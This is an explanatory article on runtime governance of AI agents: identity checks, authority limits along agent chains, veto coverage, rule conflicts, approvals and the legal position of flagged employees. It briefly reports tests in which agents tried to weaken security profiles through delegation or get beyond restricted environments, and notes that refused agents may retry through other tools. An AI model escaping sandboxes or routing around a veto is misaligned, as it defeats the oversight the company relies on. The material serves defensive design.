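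The engine can pause the task or end it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* has three outcomes: pass, steer and block. Steering can pause the task, save the steps so far and resume from there once a person has decided. Blocking ends the task as a failure. A pause is often better when a new flag arrives, because the flag may well be wrong and ending the task would force the employee to start again. After a pause, the engine must repeat its checks before the next step, since other facts may have changed.

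### Whose status the check tests

The engine also has to test the right party's status. An agent can reach a resource through Entra in three ways, and Microsoft attaches the access policy to a different subject in each:

| How the agent gets access | Whom Entra issues the token to | Where the policy attaches |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in user | The user | Users or groups |
| Under its own identity | The agent | The agent's identity, or the blueprint (template) from which it was created |
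| Through its own user account | The account created for the agent | All such accounts together |

The first way suits an assistant that reads an employee's email for her. The second suits an agent that produces a report every night with nobody signed in. The third suits agents that work like members of staff, with their own mailbox and access to team chats. In the second and third cases, the policy can check the agent's risk status but can respond only by blocking access. Entra can't prompt an agent to confirm its identity on a phone, as it could with a person.

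Each token has exactly one subject, so a policy that tests the employee's insider risk can stop the export only if the sales agent acts on her behalf rather than under its own identity.

This suggests that the company's rule must identify the requester as well as the agent, though that is an inference from how Entra issues tokens, not a recommendation by Microsoft. Conversely, when the agent acts for an employee with a clean record, a policy attached only to the employee would miss a warning about the agent. To check both, the company could have the gateway in front of the export tool look up the requester's record and the agent's record on every call.

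The requester's name should come from the sign-in system, because an agent that supplied it as text could name the wrong person, either by mistake or because a document misled it. The company also needs a rule for exports that run when no requester is signed in. Suppose the employee scheduled a weekly export in March and the security team flagged her in April. The next export would still send her the file. The company could record a responsible person for every scheduled task and check that person's status each time the task runs. If no one is recorded, the status is unknown and the export should stop.

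### Authority along a chain of agents

A system can also lose track of who made a request when agents delegate, passing work and authority to one another. Suppose the sales agent calls an analysis agent, which calls a delivery agent that exports files for many teams. If the delivery agent used its own full authority, the employee could get through the chain what her own agent could not give her.

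To prevent this, Tripathi and colleagues let authority shrink along a chain but never grow. At each call, the next agent works under the stricter of the two security profiles. It may use only the tools and data that both agents can use, and it gets the smaller of the two budgets. If either agent needs a person's approval for an action, the requirement carries over. The table applies these rules to a request from an employee with no flag:

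| | Sales agent | Analysis agent | Delivery agent | Delivery agent's authority for this request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security profile | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Tools | Search, summarise, export | Search, summarise, export | Summarise, export, email | Summarise, export |
| Data | Customers, products | Customers, finance | Customers, products, finance | Customers |
| Budget | $10 left | $6 | $8 | $6 |
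| Exports need approval | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A "high" profile means stricter checks and fuller records, not wider access. If the employee is flagged, the company can remove "export" from the sales agent's tools for her requests. The delivery agent can then only summarise for her, but it can still export files for other people.

Tripathi and colleagues prove that, under this rule, no agent gets more authority than its caller had, and that the rule removes no more authority than the agents' own limits require. Budgets need an extra condition when an agent makes several calls at once. With $10 left, the sales agent could otherwise give $10 to each of three agents. The software reserves money for each call before the call starts, and the reservations plus whatever the sales agent keeps for itself can't exceed $10.

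Tripathi and colleagues compared their design with a system that checked only users' roles and lists of permitted tools. The simpler system let an agent work under a weaker profile than its caller's in 31 of 188 cases, while their design never did. This result mainly confirms that the software follows its own rule, which always selects the stricter profile. Their design also interfered with 46 of 1,094 safe actions, against 23 for the simpler system, and raised the median decision time from 38 to 71 milliseconds. They created the test workload themselves, so the amount of interference and delay may differ in other organisations.

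The rule has a practical drawback, because companies often use several agents so that each can have only a few tools. In the example, the delivery agent can't send email for this request because neither agent before it has an email tool. The company could give the sales and analysis agents email tools to make the chain work, but then two more agents could send email directly. A better design might give each agent two lists, one of tools it may use and one of tools it may ask other agents to use. The veto would then have to remove "export" from both lists.

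An agent that delegates a task passes authority down the chain and gets information back. If the analysis agent reads confidential financial data and returns a summary, the sales agent then holds some of that information. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes returning the sensitivity level and any barrier notes with the result, so that later checks on the sales agent take them into account. How much more should be returned is an open problem, including whether a violation by the analysis agent should count against the sales agent.

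### A veto governs only the routes it covers

Even if every agent in the chain follows these rules, customer data may still leave the company by a route that has no check. Wu and colleagues argue that a veto is "always path-relative", meaning that it blocks an action only on the route where the check sits. The veto is complete only if it covers every feasible route, including those used for maintenance and recovery.

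Wu and colleagues' worked example is a device that signs digital documents. One party sends it commands, a second controls the final check and the signing, and a third installs updates. A signature ordinarily requires both the first and second parties, but the third can sign alone during maintenance. The second party's veto therefore has no effect during maintenance, even if it never fails on the ordinary route. Wu and colleagues also count three approvers as one independent party if a single administrator manages their accounts, so counting approvals doesn't settle who is in control.

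For the export veto, their method leads to four questions:

- Who can alter the rule or the facts that it tests?
- Who can supply everything the check needs in order to say yes? If the sales managers controlled both the risk statuses and the approvals, the check would add no independent protection.
- Who can switch the check off while exports keep working?
- Which routes for customer data don't pass through the check?

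A single administrator may be able to do all of these things. Wu and colleagues don't always treat this as a defect, because somebody must be able to repair the system. They call their method analytical and don't claim that it finds hidden routes. When they applied it to their own company's product, the ordinary route needed five independently controlled parties, but a route that involved replacing a certificate needed only three. They couldn't establish whether every route passed through the final check.

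Coverage is limited in commercial products too. Microsoft says Conditional Access protects only resources that Entra secures, so a company using it has to register each tool with Entra before a policy can cover it. Some policies for agents that work with other agents also don't cover those agents' user accounts.

Programs that agents write for themselves create another gap, because the engine may check only the single step "run this program" and not what the program does. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests running such programs in a closed environment that turns each operation into a step the engine can check, though this is difficult in practice. In the tests by Tripathi and colleagues, the software intervened in all 104 attempts to weaken a security profile through delegation, but in only 34 of 43 attempts to get beyond a restricted environment or network. They attribute the misses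 to incomplete classification of commands.

The company should therefore list every way customer data can leave its systems and note which check governs each one. Where a route has no check, the company can add one, stop agents from using the route, or accept the risk and monitor it. Until the list is complete, the company can claim only that its agents won't export customer data for flagged employees through the tools it has covered. Those employees may still be able to get the data out by other routes.

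### What to tell the agent after a refusal

When the check stops an export, the enforcement point has to return a message to the agent. In the sample code from Tripathi and colleagues, a refusal names the condition that failed, which helps the agent finish its task. If the agent receives only "denied", it may repeat the call or try another tool, because it can't tell a prohibition from a temporary fault. If it learns that the company forbids exports of individual records for this request, it can offer a table of regional totals instead.

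The precise reason for the refusal is that the employee has been flagged as an elevated insider risk. Anything in the agent's context may reach her, either because the agent explains the refusal or because she asks about it. She may destroy evidence if she is an insider threat, but if she is innocent, as most flagged employees may be, she learns from software that she is under suspicion, and so do any colleagues who share the conversation. The company should therefore assume that the employee will learn anything it tells the agent.

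A message can give the agent what it needs without the reason:

> This request cannot include exports of individual customer records. Do not retry or send the records by another route. Summary totals are allowed. For help, contact the data access team and quote reference 4471.

The full reason for a refusal belongs in the decision log. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests a log with two levels, where many people can see that the engine refused an action but only investigators can see the sensitive details. The data access team could use the reference number to pass the case to someone with permission to read those details.

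This wording hides the flag only if other refusals use it too. If the company sends it solely to flagged employees, anyone who receives it can work out why. Suppose the same message also covers missing risk statuses, low trust scores and exports over the size limit, and that these cause forty refusals a week while flags cause ten. Then only one in five of these messages results from a flag. A flagged employee may still guess the reason, especially if she could export the same data last week and her colleagues still can.

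If the company disguises the block as a temporary technical error, the agent will reasonably try again, and an employee who believes the error is real will report it to the wrong team. If her flag is a mistake, she will also have no reason to challenge it.

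## Exceptions, conflicting rules and lifting a veto

Suppose a court orders the company to produce its customer records by Friday. The flagged employee usually prepares such files, so she asks the agent to export them. The export rule forbids this, but the court order seems to require it.

The company should first check whether the two rules conflict. The court order binds the company, while the export rule covers only exports for employees at elevated risk. If a colleague who isn't at elevated risk requests the file, the company can obey both. Having someone else act doesn't help if a legal hold forbids anyone to delete certain files and a retention policy requires the company to delete them after two years. The company then has to decide which rule prevails.

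### Three ways to settle a conflict

Joshi and colleagues give an example with three layers of authority. An organisation forbids exporting any dataset, a project allows its members to export one particular dataset, and a regulatory override allows exports in response to a subpoena.

Under fixed precedence, one type of rule always overrides the others. In Cedar, a prohibition always wins, so the subpoena has no effect unless somebody writes it into the prohibition as an exception. Explicit priorities use a separate statement to rank one named rule above another, so the company can add a subpoena rule without editing the prohibition.

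Defeasible logic gives such rankings a precise meaning. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule that also applies contradicts it. The company writes down its rules and which of them outrank which, and the software adds the facts of each request:

```
r1: the requester is flagged       =>  the export is forbidden
r2: a court has ordered the export =>  the export is obligatory
r3: a judge has sealed the data    =>  the export is forbidden
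r2 outranks r1, and r3 outranks r2
```

If the employee is flagged and there is no court order, r1 forbids the export. If there is a court order, r2 applies and defeats r1. If a judge has also sealed the data, r3 defeats r2 and the export is forbidden again. For a ban with no exceptions, the company could use a strict rule, whose conclusion always follows when its conditions hold.

If nobody has ranked r1 and r2, standard defeasible logic draws neither conclusion. An engine that denies by default would refuse the export, which protects the data but could leave the company in breach of the court order. The engine should therefore alert the legal department whenever two unranked rules conflict.

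| Method | If nobody has written an exception or a ranking | How to let the court order prevail | Who can weaken the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed precedence, as in Cedar | The ban wins | Add an exception to the ban | Anyone who can edit the ban |
| Explicit priorities | Depends on the engine's default | Add a rule and rank it above the ban | Also anyone who can add rankings |
| Defeasible logic | Neither rule wins | Add a rule and rank it above the ban | Also anyone who can add rankings |

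Fixed precedence is safer for a company with a few vetoes and simple exceptions. Rankings are easier to maintain when exceptions have their own exceptions, but the company then has to control who can add a ranking as carefully as it controls who can edit the ban.

### A waiver that outranks an export ban

AgenticRei, the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, uses explicit priorities. In their export example, one rule forbids every agent to export a regulated dataset. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from the compliance authority, and a separate statement ranks this permission above the ban. Three agents asking for the same dataset would get these results:

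| What the agent presents | What the engine finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | Only the ban applies | Refused |
| A credential from another issuer, stating that the holder is a compliance officer | The software discards the credential, so only the ban applies | Refused |
| A credential from the compliance authority | Both rules apply, and the permission ranks higher | Allowed |

The policy specifies which authority's credentials are valid, so an agent can't get a waiver from someone who merely claims the right job title. For the company's export rule, that authority would be the legal department.

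However, the published policy checks only who issued the credential, not what it is for. A credential that the compliance authority issued last year for one dataset would therefore let the agent export any regulated dataset today. A company that copies the example should also check the dataset, the recipient and the expiry date.

Joshi and colleagues use the same method for payments. An agent may not make a high-value payment alone, but a credential from the treasury authority lifts the ban. They use this to address "authority creep", in which staff gradually relax an agent's limits until it has large powers but only the oversight of a cautious pilot project. When the limit is part of the policy, raising it requires an authorised policy change. They have not yet worked out how a junior authority could add to a senior authority's rules without being able to override them. Until someone does,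 the company should let only the export rule's owner rank anything above it.

### Defeasible logic in a robot's planner

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tests defeasible deontic logic on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. One rule bans the cube from the centre cell. A higher-ranked rule permits it to enter while a sign is green. The sign turns green when the arm pushes the cube into a yellow check-in cell without having crossed the centre. If the cube has already been in the centre, the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

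They compared three planners over 400 runs each. The first ignored the rules. The second gave each predicted violation a penalty equal to half a cell's distance, so enough progress towards the goal could outweigh it. The third was the closest to a veto because it discarded any move it predicted would break a rule.

| | Ignores the rules | Counts violations as a cost | Discards forbidden moves |
|---|---|---|---|
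| Reached the goal | 99.8% | 95.8% | 66.2% |
| Kept the whole cube out of the centre while it was forbidden | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| Entered the forbidden centre, as a share of the chances to do so | 72.7% | 20.4% | 7.4% |

The third planner broke the ban least often but completed far fewer tasks. Its exception also worked, since the cube entered the centre at 53.5 per cent of its chances when the sign was green. Most of the remaining violations came from wrong facts about the cube's position, which the planner had to estimate from camera images. When Waldner and colleagues gave it the true position, the share of runs without a violation rose from 65 to 93 per cent.

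The experiment shows that ranked rules can steer a planner, taking about 17 milliseconds per decision. It used one small simulated task with about a dozen rules, so it provides little evidence about whether a company could keep hundreds of rankings consistent.

### Whether a veto with exceptions is still a veto

A rule is a veto if it would still block the action with the agent's trust score raised to its maximum and nothing else changed. The export ban is a veto even though the legal department can lift it, because the department's approval depends on a decision about the particular export, not on the score. If the ban were lifted for any agent scoring above 0.95, it would not be a veto.

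| | Release by a named authority | Release by accumulated score |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for lifting the ban | A decision about this export | Results of other tasks |
| Who answers for it | The approver | Nobody in particular |
| When it ends | After one use or at a set time | When the score happens to fall |
| What an investigator can check | The approver, the reason and the scope | The evidence and weights behind a number |

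The trust score can still affect the decision by influencing the approver. If the approval screen shows "trust score 0.98" beside the request, a busy lawyer may approve the export because the agent is reliable, even though the company's doubt is about the employee. The screen should instead show the data, the recipient and the reason for the request.

Exceptions can also become routine. If the legal department approves 98 of every 100 requests, the ban mostly causes delay. The lawyers may be approving requests without checking them, or the rule may cover too many harmless exports, in which case its owner should narrow it.

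### Outcomes short of refusal

The company doesn't have to choose between running the export and refusing it outright.

| Outcome | What happens | When it is useful | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The export waits for a missing fact or decision | The risk status is missing, or an analyst hasn't reviewed a new flag | The employee may miss a deadline |
| Escalate | A person decides | Two rules conflict, or the rule allows an approved exception | Reviews take time |
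| Reduced action | The agent does a less risky version of the task | The employee needs regional totals, not individual records | The result may not be enough for her work |

A hold needs a time limit, and the export should be refused if nobody acts before the limit expires. If the export went ahead instead, an insider could get the data by waiting.

Reduced actions need their own checks. An employee could ask for total sales by region, then by town, then by street, until each total described a single customer. The company could set a minimum number of customers for each total.

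For lower levels of insider risk, Microsoft suggests milder responses, such as asking the user to accept terms of use. This might remind a careless employee of the rules, but it would do little to stop someone who intends to steal.

### Releases that expire

Now suppose the flagged employee is the only person who can prepare the file for the court. The legal department decides to release the veto for this export, and records its decision:

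```
RELEASE 2231     lifts rule export-07, version 4
Action:          export 400 customer records to the court's secure folder
Reason:          court order, due Friday
Approved by:     two lawyers, neither of them the requester or recipient
Valid:           once, until 17:00 on Thursday
Void if:         the action, the recipient or the rule changes
```

Requiring two approvers reduces the chance that one careless or dishonest person releases the data. If each lawyer would wrongly approve 5 per cent of harmful exports and they judge independently, both would approve 0.25 per cent. If the second lawyer always copies the first, both would still approve 5 per cent. The lawyers should therefore review the request separately and record their decisions before either learns the other's.

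The approval should lapse if the action changes, because lawyers who considered sending 400 records to a court did not consider sending 100,000 to a partner company. It should also lapse if the rule changes, because the new version may forbid something the lawyers thought acceptable. In Zabolotnii's tests, accepting out-of-date approvals led to wrong decisions.

AgenticRei logs a fingerprint of the whole set of policies with each decision, so an investigator can tell which version was in force. But the fingerprint changes whenever anyone edits any policy. If a company tied approvals to it, a single edit would cancel every approval, even those unrelated to the edited policy. Giving each rule its own version number avoids this.

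Permission can also end while an action is under way. In a second experiment, three steps into each run, Waldner and colleagues withdrew the robot's permission to use the centre. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there with permission. Another rule then required the robot to move the cube out, and the robot did so by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. Logicians call this kind of rule a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a duty that applies once someone has breached another duty.

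If a release lapses halfway through an export, the equivalent duties might be to stop the transfer, close the recipient's access and tell the security team. These steps can't recover records that someone has already copied, which is another reason to split large exports into batches.

### Emergency-access accounts

Emergency-access (break-glass) accounts, which are exempt from the insider-risk block, let administrators back in after a lockout. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends at least two such accounts, with at least one exempt from every Conditional Access policy. The company should store the passwords in separate secure places that nobody can open alone. Any sign-in should trigger a high-priority alert, and someone should review each use afterwards. Microsoft also recommends testing the accounts every quarter.

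These accounts are a poor way to release the export veto because they bypass every access policy, while the lawyers' release lifts one rule for one export. They also don't belong to a particular person, so the sign-in log alone doesn't show who used them. The company should use them to repair a faulty policy, and then run any approved export through the normal checks. No agent should be able to obtain their passwords.

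### When the reviewer is overloaded or under suspicion

Every hold and escalation adds to somebody's work. If 50 exports a week need a review and each takes ten minutes, the reviewer spends more than eight hours a week on them. If she has only half that time, she has to rush or let the queue grow. The software should keep unreviewed exports on hold however long the queue gets, and the company should add reviewers or narrow the rule. The company can check whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally adding a test request that they should refuse.

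The approver may also be the flagged person. Before accepting an approval, the software should confirm that the approver is neither the requester nor the recipient, and that the approver's risk status is "none" or "low". It should also reject approvals from people who report to the requester, since they may find it hard to refuse.

If the head of the legal department is flagged, a named deputy should take over without being told why. The case is harder if the chief information security officer is under suspicion, because that person owns the export rule and leads the team that sets the flags. Someone outside the security team, such as the company's top lawyer, needs the authority to act, and the company should decide who that is before it has a suspect.

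### When blocking costs more than it saves

The company also has to decide whether a flag justifies a block at all. Let p be the share of flags that are right, H the average harm that a block prevents when the flag is right, and C the cost of a false veto. Blocking pays on average if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

H / C > (1 − p) / p

With the invented detector that is right about 8 per cent of the time, and the second check that raises this to 59 per cent, the results are:

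| Which employees the company blocks | Share of flags that are right | Harm must exceed | If a false veto costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the detector flags | 8% | About 11 times the cost of a false veto | About $2,200 |
| Only those the second check confirms | 59% | About 0.7 times the cost | About $140 |

H is an average over all of an insider's requests, and most may be harmless. If only one in ten of them would cause harm, fewer than 1 per cent of the exports blocked on the detector's flags would be harmful. Blocking would then be worthwhile only if a harmful export cost about 120 times as much as a false veto, or $24,000. A stolen customer database could easily cost more than that, but a list of ten office addresses probably wouldn't. So the same flag may justify blocking large exports but not small ones.

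The second row overstates the benefit of the extra check because it leaves out the insiders whom the check wrongly clears. The check clears about 95 honest employees and, on average, 1.8 insiders. Blocking this group as well would be worthwhile only if H were more than about 53 times C. The company would do better to trust the check for most exports, but it might reasonably block everyone the detector flags when the export contains its most sensitive data.

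The second check takes time, and an insider could export the data before it finishes. The company could therefore hold exports when the detector raises a flag, and refuse them only if the second check confirms it. Honest employees who are flagged would then face a short delay instead of a refusal.

### When failing closed does harm

The calculation changes when a false veto can injure someone. For example, a doctor might ask a hospital's agent to send a patient's record to another hospital's emergency department. If the doctor has been wrongly flagged, the agent refuses and the patient's treatment is delayed. If such a delay does as much harm as a leak, blocking reduces expected harm only when more than half of the flags are right.

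A failed lookup is worse because it affects every doctor at once. Microsoft warns that when an access requirement becomes unavailable, users may lose access to their applications and administrators may be unable to manage the system. Sales staff who can't export data for an afternoon lose some work, but a hospital may not be able to wait that long.

Before any outage, the hospital should decide for each action which checks fail closed. It could refuse bulk exports whenever the doctor's status is elevated or unknown, but let the agent send a single patient's record to a verified hospital in an emergency, with the software alerting a reviewer immediately. An insider could misuse this route, so the hospital should limit how many records each doctor can send before a person has to approve more. The hospital should also state in its policy that the flag is no longer a veto on these emergency transfers.

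### The legal position of a flagged employee

The cost comparison combines the employee's losses and the company's savings in one total, although she may suffer most of the harm from a mistake. In the EU, two laws limit what the company can do to her based on a flag.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for certain contracts, decisions that the law authorises and explicit consent. A single blocked export probably isn't significant enough, but a week without access to any company system might be, and an automatic dismissal almost certainly would be. An analyst's review can take a decision outside Article 22 only if the analyst really examines the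 case and can change the result.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. An employee could argue that her risk level is such a score when the export rule is applied automatically based on it, though the case concerned credit, not workplace access.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text under discussion among member states appeared to drop that change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the separate AI changes took effect in July 2026.

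The second law, the EU AI Act, classes some workplace systems as high-risk, including those meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) point in two directions on insider-risk software:

- They count "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behaviour, which suggests that the software is high-risk.
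- They exclude systems that an employer uses purely and exclusively to protect property and company assets, which suggests that it may not be.

The company can therefore argue for the exclusion if it uses the ratings only to stop data from leaving, but that argument fails if managers also consult them when deciding on promotions or dismissals. The guidelines also exclude tools that warn workers about mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong person, but only if nobody else at the employer sees the warning. Insider-risk alerts go to analysts, so this exclusion wouldn't cover them.

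According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), neither adding a human reviewer nor splitting one system into several linked ones removes high-risk status. The guidelines are only a draft. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that even the final version won't be binding, and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The main duties for high-risk workplace systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Employers will then have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign competent people to oversee it.

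### Notice, challenge and correction

Whatever the law requires, a company that blocks people on uncertain flags needs a way to correct mistaken ones. It can tell all staff in advance that it monitors data movements, and explain what a risk level can block and how to challenge one. This notice doesn't reveal who is under investigation.

The company can delay telling an employee about her flag while an investigation needs to stay secret, but it should set a date for reviewing the delay so that it doesn't become permanent by default. Under the GDPR she can generally ask for the personal data the company holds about her and have errors corrected, though national law may restrict these rights during some investigations.

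Someone who didn't set the flag should hear her challenge and check whether the logs recorded her own actions or an agent's, whether her job explains the activity, and whether the flag has expired. If the flag was wrong, the company should clear it, end any restrictions that depended on it, and correct any score it affected.

The company should also track how many challenges succeed. The Commission's guidelines describe a ride-hailing platform that has formal human oversight but where appeals rarely change the result. At the company with 109 flagged employees, about 100 of the flags are wrong. If everyone challenged their flag and only five succeeded, the appeals process would be failing nearly all of the honest employees.
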